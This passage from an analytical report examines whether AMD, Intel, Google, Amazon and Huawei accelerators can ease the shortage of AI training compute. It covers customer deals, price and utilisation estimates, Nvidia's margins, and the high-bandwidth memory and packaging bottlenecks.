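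This estimate is rough because it combines a price from a press report with cost ratios from a different machine, and the Rubin figure comes from another model with its own assumptions. Still, it is of the same order as AMD's claim that Helios produces up to 30 percent more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin, which would make each token up to 23 percent cheaper. AMD's figure is for inference with one open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and AMD based it on estimated speeds and projected hourly prices.

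Lower utilisation could cancel the saving. At the middle of the price range, Helios is 18 percent cheaper, so it would lose its price advantage if it ran at 33 percent utilisation and Vera Rubin ran at 40. The MI300X trailed the H100 by a wider margin than this in SemiAnalysis' multiplication tests. The MI355X's results against the B200 suggest that AMD could now keep the gap small enough on a single server, but there is no comparable public evidence for thousands of linked chips.

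Nvidia's margin would also let it match an 18 percent discount and remain very profitable, in which case developers would save money without buying from AMD. So far, AMD's discount has not always reached people who rent its chips. Chen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*, described their rental prices as inflated.

### Who has ordered AMD's chips, and for what

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several chip generations, about three times its data-centre capacity at the end of that year. Deployment of the first gigawatt was due to begin in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI gains the right to these shares in stages as it buys more chips, provided AMD's share price reaches certain targets and OpenAI meets technical and commercial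 milestones.

The warrant works as a very large discount. Shan and colleagues say its last stage requires a share price of $600, at which 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. They calculate that OpenAI and Meta, which has a similar arrangement, could get back close to 105 percent of what they spend. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, since they would own a smaller share of the company. The full discount is far from certain because it depends on AMD's share price, and small developers get none of it.

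Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's MI455X accelerators in Helios racks. AMD (2026) says the two companies will also use Claude to speed up the development of ROCm. At the same launch, AMD named Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among Helios customers.

Meta and AMD are planning gigawatt-scale deployments, but most of Meta's orders are for a version of the MI455X with four compute dies instead of eight and half as many memory stacks. Meta's infrastructure teams chose it for recommendation systems, which decide what users see in their feeds. Shan and colleagues consider it terrible for language models and report that TBD Lab, Meta's group for advanced models, has no interest in it.

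Microsoft used the MI300X but skipped AMD's next two generations because of poor software and unreliable memory. It has now ordered AMD's Helios racks, and Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be their main user. OpenAI has said it will use several deployment partners, so some of Microsoft's order may already be counted in OpenAI's six gigawatts.

AMD markets Helios for both training and inference, and none of these companies has ruled out training on it, but the more specific evidence is mostly about inference. AMD's main performance claims are in tokens per dollar, and Anthropic ran inference software on AMD hardware. OpenAI's plans are broader. AMD (2026) describes joint work on Triton, a programming language that OpenAI uses for research, and on Gluon, which it uses for demanding work such as inference. The two companies are also tuning "GPT-class workloads" for Helios, which could mean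 training or inference.

Few of these chips were in service by December 2026. AMD said in July that Helios was in full production and would start shipping by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). OpenAI had already been preparing software on early Helios systems for several months and expected to bring the first racks online in the fourth quarter, with most of the growth in 2027. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally* still described the server maker HPE as "slated to ship" them. It is unclear how many racks customers have received.

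Starting with inference makes sense for developers. A finished model can run on a single rack or less, so a failure affects only some users, whose requests can be sent to other machines. But a failure in a large training run can hold up tens of thousands of chips.

AMD's chips can ease the shortage of training compute even if they only do inference, because they free other accelerators for training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about two-thirds as much on inference as on research and training in 2025. If Anthropic had moved all its inference to additional AMD chips, and the freed chips had been suitable for training, it could have increased its research and training compute by roughly two-thirds.

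## What does Intel add to the supply of training compute?

Intel makes the main processors in many of the world's servers but has never sold many accelerators for training. Its newest accelerator, the GPU D-series, is an inference card. Intel could still ease the shortage of training compute indirectly, by taking over inference work so that other companies' chips are free for training, or by helping to make those chips in its factories.

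### The Gaudi chips

In 2019 Intel paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, an Israeli start-up that made the Gaudi training chips. Gaudi 2 came out in 2022, and Intel entered it in MLPerf, where one test was training GPT-3 for a small part of its full run. A group of 384 Gaudi 2s took 311 minutes in June 2023. A year later, after Intel had added 8-bit training, 1,024 of them took 67 minutes. But 512 H100s had taken 64 minutes in 2023, so a Gaudi 2 was about half as fast as an H100 on this test.

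In 2024, Intel used Gaudi 3 to compete on price. It published a list price of $125,000 for eight accelerators on a shared board, or about $15,600 each. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid roughly $28,000 for an H100 that year. Gaudi 3 had a peak speed of about 1.8 × 10^15 operations a second at both 16 and 8 bits. At these prices, it offered more than three times as much peak speed per dollar as the H100 at 16 bits, and about 1.6 times as much at 8 bits.

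Intel itself expected a much smaller advantage in practice, projecting that 64 Gaudi 3s would train Llama 2 70B up to 15 percent faster than 64 H100s. Cottier and colleagues estimated that accelerators made up 44 percent of the cost of a training run, so Intel's 44 percent discount would cut the total by about 19 percent. The full 15 percent speedup would bring the saving to about 30 percent. That is nearly $30 million for the example run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs a little under $100 million on H100s by the amortised method.

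Few developers took the offer. Intel's 2024 sales target for Gaudi was $500 million, which at list price would buy 32,000 Gaudi 3s, about as many as the example run needs. In October 2024 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said the company would miss even this target. He blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was too hard to use.

Intel's software problem was worse than AMD's. PyTorch ran on Gaudi, but because Gaudi is not a GPU, developers had to rewrite their custom kernels with Intel's tools. AMD's programming language is so close to CUDA that a tool can translate much of the CUDA code automatically.

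Intel also gave developers little reason to tune their training code for Gaudi. Before Gaudi 3 went on sale, Intel had said that its successor, Falcon Shores, would be a GPU, so developers could expect to have to tune their code again within a year or two. In January 2025, Intel decided not to sell Falcon Shores and kept it as an internal test chip. Peddie (2026), in *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap*, reports that Intel still sells Gaudi 3 and supports Gaudi 2, but has shifted its plans from Gaudi to programmable GPUs. Saving $30 million on one run would do little to make up for delaying a frontier model by a year, or for writing software that the next chip can't use.

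Gaudi 3 was also late. It reached customers in volume towards the end of 2024, just as Nvidia began shipping Blackwell racks with 72 linked GPUs, compared with eight accelerators in a Gaudi 3 server.

### The GPU D-series

Intel announced the D-series under the code name Crescent Island in 2025 and published its main specifications on 12 October 2026. The air-cooled card draws 350 watts and fits a standard PCIe slot, the connector that ordinary servers use for add-in cards. It uses LPDDR5X, the low-power memory found in laptops and phones, instead of HBM, which is faster but more expensive.

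| | Intel GPU D-series | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed, operations a second | 1.3 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 20 × 10^15 |
| Memory | 160–480 GB | 80 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB a second | 3.35 TB a second | 23.3 TB a second |
| Link to other accelerators, each way | About 64 GB a second | 450 GB a second | 1,800 GB a second |

Intel's own card has 160 gigabytes of memory, and only cards from partner companies can have more, including the advertised 480, according to *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026), a presentation by two Intel chip architects. Intel says that a single card can run a model with 300 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 300 gigabytes and needs a partner's card. At 4 bits, it takes up 150, which would leave hardly any room on Intel's card for users' conversations.

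At 8 bits and 40 percent utilisation, about 22,000 of Intel's D-series cards could do 10^26 operations in 100 days, so arithmetic speed alone does not rule them out for training. The problem is that they exchange data through their PCIe slots and a PCIe switch, at about a seventh of the H100's speed (last row of the table).

In the earlier example of eight H100s sharing a layer of Llama 3 405B, the chips spend about 9 milliseconds on arithmetic and 2 on combining their results. Eight D-series cards would need about 7 milliseconds for the arithmetic if they worked at 8 bits and reached the same share of their peak speed. Combining the results would take about 15 milliseconds, so the cards would spend two-thirds of their time waiting. Pipeline parallelism requires less traffic between cards and would make better use of their large memory, but they would still have to average their updates through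 the same slots.

Inference is less demanding than training. Mohan and Jiang compare Llama 2 70B, from 2023, with Kimi K2, a newer mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 takes up 7.5 times as much memory, but the chips read 4.4 times less data for each token because they use only a few experts at a time. A card with a lot of slow memory therefore suits models like Kimi K2 better than models like Llama 2 70B.

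The D-series should do best at prefill, the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's prompt. Prefill, like large training runs, depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth. The card can do about 870 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, compared with 590 for an H100 at 8 bits.

Writing the answer is harder for Intel's chip, because memory bandwidth then limits its speed. One remedy is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Published results collected by Mohan and Jiang show 2.9 to 4.9 tokens per pass for models with many small experts. Any accelerator can use this method, so it doesn't close the gap with faster chips.

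Customers could not yet buy the D-series in autumn 2026. Intel was supplying samples to some customers and preparing the commercial launch with server makers and cloud companies, according to *인텔, AI 추론용 GPU 'D시리즈' 공개…에이전틱 AI 시장 공략* (권, 2026).

Intel has described Jaguar Shores, its longer-term design, as a rack-scale system. That would be closer to what frontier training needs, but Intel has disclosed too little to compare it with Rubin or Helios. A chip of that class would almost certainly need HBM, so Intel would have to compete for memory that the D-series does not use.

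### How many cards would free a training cluster?

The D-series needs neither HBM nor the packaging that joins HBM to a processor, so Intel could in principle build it without reducing Nvidia's or AMD's output.

The number of D-series cards needed to free an H100 from inference depends on the workload. It takes about 1.5 cards to match an H100's peak arithmetic throughput and 2.2 to match its memory bandwidth.

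| H100s to free for training | Number of H100s | Cards needed, if arithmetic is the limit | Cards needed, if memory bandwidth is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 44,000 | 65,000 |
| A tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | 170,000 | 260,000 | 380,000 |
| Enough for GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute in 100 days | 270,000 | 410,000 | 600,000 |

Even the smallest of these figures is larger than the number of Gaudi 3s in the sales target that Intel missed. Newer chips take more Gaudi 3s to replace, with four or five needed for each GB300 and 13 to 15 for each Rubin.

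The cards would also have to be cheap. A GB300 costs about $43,000, so a D-series card would have to sell for less than $8,000 to $11,000 to match it on accelerator price alone. That looks possible for a card without HBM, but even ordinary memory is expensive in 2026. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) attributes the slump in PC sales mainly to a global memory shortage, which AI data centres have largely caused. One 480-gigabyte card uses as much memory as 30 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

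It is also unclear whose factories would make the chip. HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X* noted in August 2026 that Intel had named the manufacturing process for its other new products but not for this one. Making the chip in Intel's own factories would add to the world's supply of AI silicon, but making it at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that produces Nvidia's and AMD's processors, may take capacity from those companies.

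Electricity is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because some of it could come from older data centres that are no use for frontier training. These buildings lack the liquid cooling Nvidia's racks need, but they can house air-cooled cards. The 260,000 to 380,000 cards in the table's second row would draw 90 to 130 megawatts, not counting the servers around them, and the freed H100s would still draw power.

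The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that developers would use the freed chips for training. OpenAI and Anthropic have more demand for tokens than they can serve, so cheap inference cards might just let them serve more customers. Intel is also marketing the D-series first to other companies, those that run open models. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Intel has demonstrated support for one such model, Meta's Muse Spark Open. If those companies gave up rented H100s, the chips would return to the rental market, and small developers would benefit before the frontier laboratories did.

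### Intel as a manufacturer

Intel's other way to add supply is to make chips that other companies design, through its contract manufacturing division, Intel Foundry. The division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly all of that came from Intel's own product divisions. Outside customers paid $411 million, some of it for one-off projects, and the division lost $1.9 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목*. Bernstein estimates that foundries receive $1 billion to $1.2 billion for the processors in a one-gigawatt data centre. Intel's outside revenue for the quarter would therefore cover the processors for about 0.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, even if all of it had come from AI processors.

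Intel's factories are improving. Shilov (2026) reports in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that 70 percent of the chips made with 18A, Intel's most advanced process in production, now work. Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, says that two strategically important customers are interested in an improved version, 18A-P, and that others are discussing the next process, 14A. Tan will not name them. Intel plans trial production on 14A for 2027, so accelerators made with it are unlikely to reach data centres in large numbers before 2028.

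Intel's packaging could help sooner. TSMC's CoWoS-S, one version of its advanced packaging, places the processor and its memory side by side on a large slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Intel's EMIB needs much less silicon because it embeds small silicon bridges in the base of the package, only where two chips meet. It also doesn't depend on TSMC's packaging lines.

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, Intel's advanced packaging technology. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft to Use Intel's EMIB Advanced Packaging Technology* reports that Intel will package the next generations of the Maia accelerators and Cobalt processors that Microsoft designs for its Azure cloud. Two earlier Maia chips used TSMC's CoWoS-S packaging, so the deal could leave some of TSMC's packaging capacity for others. But Microsoft and Intel gave no quantities or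 contract value, as 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026) notes. TSMC still makes the compute silicon for the newest model, Maia 300, and Microsoft uses the current Maia 200 for inference.

Nvidia has also invested in Intel, agreeing in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of its shares at $23.28 each, but it did not commit to having Intel make its accelerators. Under the same agreement, Intel designs server processors that connect directly to Nvidia's accelerators, as well as PC chips that include Nvidia graphics.

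Intel could add far more training compute by packaging other companies' accelerators than by selling the D-series. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* compares the card's 1.3 × 10^15 operations a second with Rubin's 17.5 × 10^15. At those speeds, 10,000 additional Rubin-class chips, which developers could use for training, would equal about 135,000 D-series cards. Intel's packaging would add to the supply only if packaging were limiting production. If TSMC had no spare processors or the memory makers had no spare HBM, Intel would only package chips that TSMC would have packaged anyway.

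Intel can't make enough Xeon server processors to meet demand, partly because it lacks the organic bases on which it assembles advanced packages, and EMIB needs those bases too. Its data-centre division earned an operating profit of $3 billion on $7.3 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so Intel has good reason to put its own products first. Tan calls raising the supply of Xeons the company's immediate priority. Some Xeons do support training, since reinforcement learning for coding agents needs ordinary processors to run the programs that the models write.

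## Which other chips already compete with Nvidia in training?

Developers have already trained frontier models on non-Nvidia accelerators. Google trains its Gemini models on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon for Claude. In China, where US export rules limit what Nvidia can sell, some developers have begun to train on domestic chips. Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the best known of these.

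### Who sells the computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many accelerators each of the largest designers sells and converts them to H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit speed. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates and accounts for a later correction to Amazon's sales. Its figures for the last quarter of 2025 come from Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses the same measure.

| Designer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
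|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 85% | 64% | 65% |
| Google | 15% | 14% | 21% |
| AMD | Not counted | 11% | 5% |
| Amazon | Not counted | 8% | 5% |
| Huawei | Not counted | 3% | 4% |

Epoch AI has figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, which explains most of the apparent sharp drop in Nvidia's share between 2023 and 2024. Comparing Nvidia with Google alone is fairer. Nvidia's share of their combined sales fell from 85 percent in 2023 to 82 percent in 2024 and 76 percent in 2025. Among all five companies, Nvidia's share held steady in 2025, while Google's rose and AMD's and Amazon's fell.

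Epoch AI's estimates are rough. Most of its ranges span a factor of two, and it is least confident in the Amazon figures. In March 2026 it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own figure, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The data also cover sales of all kinds, so they don't show how many of the chips are used for training.

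Google's TPU sales grew quickly in 2026, but its share of the market may not have grown. Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates their computing power at 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's total. If the whole market kept growing 2.5-fold a year, total sales that quarter were roughly 9 million H100-equivalents and Google's share was about 22 percent, no higher than at the end of 2025.

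### Google's TPUs

*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that Google trained Gemini 3 and every earlier Gemini model entirely on TPUs. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs. Gemini 3 and the two Claude models were among the best models of late 2025, so they are strong evidence that TPUs can handle frontier training.

Google's TPUs are built around large grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly from one to the next, so the chips access memory less often. For years they were slower on paper than Nvidia's chips, partly because Google put reliability ahead of peak speed. The seventh generation, Ironwood, is only about 10 percent slower on paper than Nvidia's GB200, though it became generally available a year after Blackwell.

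Google's advantage in training is the number of chips it can link. Nvidia and AMD connect 72 accelerators through switches inside a rack. Google puts 64 of its Ironwood chips in a rack, arranged as a cube four chips wide, and connects each chip directly to six neighbours. Chips on opposite faces also connect to each other, making the network a torus. Optical switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another, can then join 144 racks into a single group of 9,216 chips. If one rack fails, the switches can substitute another from elsewhere in the building.

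Developers seldom use the maximum number of chips, because a larger group is more likely to contain a broken one. Google's standard options range from 4 to 2,048 chips.

In a torus of 4,096 TPUs, 16 along each side, data may have to cross 24 links to reach the farthest chip, while any two GPUs in an Nvidia rack communicate through a switch. The TPU network therefore works best when each chip exchanges data mainly with its neighbours. Expert parallelism, in which every chip sends data to many others, is harder to arrange.

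For most of the TPU's history, outsiders could only rent it from Google's cloud. That changed in October 2025, when Anthropic and Google confirmed a deal for up to one million TPUs. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwood TPUs in finished racks from Broadcom for about $10 billion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, later named Anthropic as the customer behind an order of that size. Anthropic is renting the other 600,000 from Google. Patel and colleagues estimate the rent at $1.60 per TPU-hour and the contract at $42 billion, which implies a lease of about five years.

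In April 2026, Anthropic secured another five gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. By September, Broadcom put Anthropic's demand at five gigawatts of chips in the following year and ten more the year after (Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*). Anthropic's agreement with AMD covers only two gigawatts.

Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are helping to finance data centres for Anthropic and OpenAI, starting with $35 billion for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment already under way.

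### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon said in February 2026 that it had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and that customers had reserved all of them. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, so together they match more than 900,000 H100s in peak speed.

Anthropic probably uses most of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that two sites of Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had about one million Trainium2s at the end of 2025, with roughly 714,000 in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. Together they provided nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about 40 percent of OpenAI's total at the time. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle became the world's largest AI data centre by computing power in June 2025, though others have since overtaken it.

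The public evidence for Trainium as a training chip is weaker than the evidence for TPUs. Patel and colleagues say that TPUs and Trainium made up most of the hardware used to train and run Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. Google trained Gemini 3 only on TPUs, so Anthropic must have used the Trainium chips for Opus 4.5. But Patel and colleagues don't say how much of Opus 4.5's training ran on Trainium, and Anthropic could have used many of the chips for inference.

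Trainium3 followed in December 2025, and Amazon said two months later that customers were using it for production work. Amazon gave no sales figure, so Epoch AI left the chip out of its estimates, which may understate Amazon's share.

### Huawei's Ascend

TSMC makes nearly all the processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. US export rules restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, so it makes its Ascend accelerators through a separate supply chain. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 910B has about a third of an H100's peak speed, and the newer 910C has about three-quarters. The US Commerce Department estimates that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimates about 800,000. The lower figure may include only chips made entirely in China.

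Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on its Ascend chips. In 2025 its engineers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of them at 30 percent utilisation. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. If Meituan's chips were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, the cluster was equivalent to about 38,000 Nvidia H100s, more than the 29,000 needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

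According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models but are only beginning to train new ones. One reason is their software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Smuggling also suggests this preference. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

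Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company statements that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger also needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly two and a half times as much as a data centre full of GB300s.

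Even so, Horinger is large enough for some frontier training. If Huawei used the whole site for one run at 30 percent utilisation, it could do 10^26 operations in about 48 days. A run of the size estimated for GPT-6 Astra would take more than a year.

Huawei puts little pressure on Nvidia's prices outside China. Its sales depend on export rules and on Beijing's efforts to make data centres use domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese chip makers have delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs but remain five to ten years behind Nvidia and AMD in data-centre chips. Epoch AI expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's output until about 2028, when the lower speed of its chips will become a greater handicap.

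### Who saves Nvidia's margin

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At a gross margin of 75 to 80 percent, it would sell for $25,000 to $32,000. A company that designs its own accelerator can avoid most of that markup, although it usually has to pay another company a margin.

Google's Ironwood costs about $5,000 to make. Broadcom handles the physical design and the orders to TSMC, and takes a margin of around 60 percent, so Google pays about $12,000 per chip. At a 75 percent margin, it would pay $20,000. Amazon saves more because it bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs and pays its remaining design partners much less than Google pays Broadcom. A Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000.

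These prices leave out the designer's own engineers and software, which cost about the same however many chips it makes. A billion-dollar design would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip if the company made a million, but $100,000 if it made 10,000. Only companies with enormous demand can save money by designing their own chips. Microsoft and Meta have their own chips too, but produce far fewer than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Meta has ordered a gigawatt of its own chips from Broadcom, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027, and OpenAI has committed to 1.3 gigawatts of its chip for that year.

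Outside customers get part of the saving. Patel and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood costs Google 44 percent less to own and run than an Nvidia GB200, and costs Anthropic about 30 percent less to rent. On those figures, Anthropic gets about two-thirds of the saving. Google keeps the rest, and probably earns more than cloud companies do by renting out Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic is also a favoured customer. Its estimated price is at the low end of those Patel and colleagues have heard, and it has helped Google improve the TPU's hardware and software. Because it employs former Google engineers who know the chip well, Patel and colleagues expect it to reach 40 percent utilisation on TPUs, compared with 30 percent on a GB300. At those rates, useful computation would cost Anthropic 52 percent less on TPUs. With equal utilisation, it would cost 36 percent less.

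Other developers would find it harder to use TPUs. Google doesn't offer customers its best internal tools, and by late 2025 it had not released the source code of its TPU compiler, the program that translates a developer's code into instructions for the chip. The hardware also doesn't fit ordinary data centres. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025), a summary of an interview, describes racks three times the standard width with Google's own liquid cooling, so cloud companies would need new buildings. Nvidia has also invested in many neoclouds, which gives them a strong reason not to offer a rival's chips.

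Researchers outside the large companies still mostly use Nvidia chips. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted the accelerators named in open research papers and found that mentions of TPUs fell 7 percent, even as Google's sales grew rapidly. Mentions of AMD chips nearly doubled, but only to 472.

### Has competition lowered Nvidia's price?

Patel and colleagues argue that TPUs have already saved OpenAI about 30 percent on all its Nvidia hardware, before it had installed any. In their account, Nvidia offered to buy shares in OpenAI instead of cutting its prices, because a price cut would have lowered its gross margin and alarmed investors. OpenAI could then spend the money on Nvidia's chips.

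The figure roughly matches the deal that Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion while OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of its systems. That is up to $10 billion per gigawatt, a third of the $30 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of computing hardware and networking.

But this is only loosely a discount, because Nvidia would get OpenAI shares in return. If the shares were worth what Nvidia paid, OpenAI would have raised capital and still paid full price for its chips. OpenAI would save money only if Nvidia overpaid for the shares or offered better terms than any other investor would. AMD's warrant is closer to a real discount, because OpenAI receives AMD shares without selling any of its own.

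There is some evidence that Google's TPUs prompted Nvidia's offer to OpenAI. Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Scrambled to Rescue a Stalled Deal From Collapse With OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that talks stalled in the summer and that Huang returned to them after hearing OpenAI might use Google's chips. Nvidia says it does not require the companies it invests in to use its technology. It may also have wanted to help a large customer that could not pay for ten gigawatts from its own revenue.

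The 30 percent figure has been widely repeated, but the reports add no evidence for it. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30% on Nvidia*, for instance, relies on the same SemiAnalysis article. The technology writer M.G. Siegler mentions estimates of 10 to 15 percent, but those are for the savings from leasing Nvidia's chips instead of buying them.

Nvidia has cut a price before. In September 2024, the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that H100s sold for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent reductions. AMD's MI300X was already on the market, but Nvidia was also about to replace the H100 with Blackwell, which would have lowered the price anyway.

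Competition over financing is easier to see. In 2025 Google promised to cover the data-centre rent of Fluidstack, a neocloud that hosts TPUs, if Fluidstack could not pay. Patel and colleagues say they had not seen such an arrangement in the neocloud market before, and that it quickly became the standard. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes Nvidia's own guarantees for cloud companies, which also make borrowing cheaper without reducing Nvidia's reported margin.

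Nvidia chooses which companies get this kind of help. According to TBPN Digest, even Meta could not get the terms OpenAI got, because Meta is too large and already publicly traded.

Nvidia's accounts also make it very unlikely that the company cut prices on all its products. A 30 percent cut, with production costs unchanged, would have lowered its gross margin from 75 percent to about 64 percent, but the margin was 74.8 percent a year after SemiAnalysis published its estimate.

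## Does another chip designer increase the total supply?

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete for customers, but they depend on the same few companies for parts. Until those companies can make more, most of the extra parts one designer gets will come out of another's share. A new designer can still add to the world's computing power if its chips get more performance from the same scarce parts, or if its orders lead suppliers to build new plants. Those plants take years to build, so competition can increase supply much less in 2027 than in 2030.

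### From silicon to a working data centre

Factories print an accelerator's processors, called logic dies, on wafers, which are silicon discs 30 centimetres across. Manufacturing processes have names such as 5 nm and 3 nm, and a smaller number means smaller transistors. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for both processes, according to Epoch AI.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. They stack thin memory dies and connect them with vertical wires. TSMC then joins the memory to the processor with its CoWoS packaging, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections.

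Server makers build the finished accelerators into racks, which the owner installs in a building with enough power to run them.

Every accelerator of a given design needs a fixed amount of each part, so the scarcest part sets the total:

chips built = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory ÷ memory per chip) and (packaging capacity ÷ packaging per chip)

If there is memory for 100,000 chips, packaging for 150,000 and logic for 200,000, the industry can build only 100,000. A second designer with an excellent processor of the same kind doesn't change that number.

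Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each part the four American designers use.

| Part | Main suppliers | Share of world supply used by the four designers | Share of their component costs, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 | 13% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all in the second half of 2025 | 63% |
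| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 80–85% by late 2025 | 15% |

The rest of the component cost is for circuit boards and other small parts.

AI chips used only a small share of advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so an AI chip designer that wanted more could outbid companies that make phones, PCs and networking equipment. HBM goes almost entirely into AI chips, so a designer that wants more of it has to outbid another AI chip designer. This changes who gets the memory but not the total supply.

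### How the shortage moved from packaging to memory

Packaging was the main limit on accelerator supply in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC expanded its packaging lines during 2025, which eased that limit, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) then ran short instead.

One cause was that each new chip needed more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, while the B300 has 288. Another was that Chinese customers rushed to buy before new US export rules took effect. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers other than the four designers took about 38 percent of the world's HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December. The rules then cut off those customers, and by the second half of 2025 the four American designers were using almost everything the memory makers produced. Nvidia's share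 rose from roughly 45 percent at the start of 2024 to more than 75 percent at the end of 2025.

When one group of buyers left the market, the remaining designers took up the memory, which is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. A new designer entering a market with no spare memory would leave them with less. The comparison is imperfect because memory makers were also raising their HBM output. Samsung's shipments to China came to only about $200 a stack, so they were probably an older type of HBM that a Blackwell chip can't use.

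The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to just over $50 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Epoch AI's ranges for the two shares, which account only for uncertainty in the cost of memory, are 48 to 56 percent and 60 to 67 percent. The rise is very likely real because these ranges don't overlap. Packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent, and logic's stayed at 13 or 14 percent.

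Given these shares, a 20 percent rise in TSMC's packaging prices would add 3 percent to the component cost of an average chip, and a 20 percent rise in logic prices would add slightly less. TrendForce forecasts that HBM prices will rise 122 percent in 2027, which would add 77 percent. Nvidia, AMD and Google would all pay the higher HBM price, so competition between them would not protect developers from it.

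### The same memory in different chips

Suppose that the memory makers can supply one million gigabytes of HBM and no more. If all of it goes into chips with 288 gigabytes each, there is enough for about 3,470 chips. If it goes into chips with 432 gigabytes, such as AMD's MI455X, there is enough for only about 2,310. A count of chips is unfair to AMD, though, because each MI455X is faster. The better measure is how much computing power a gigabyte supports:

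computing power per gigabyte = peak speed of the chip ÷ memory of the chip

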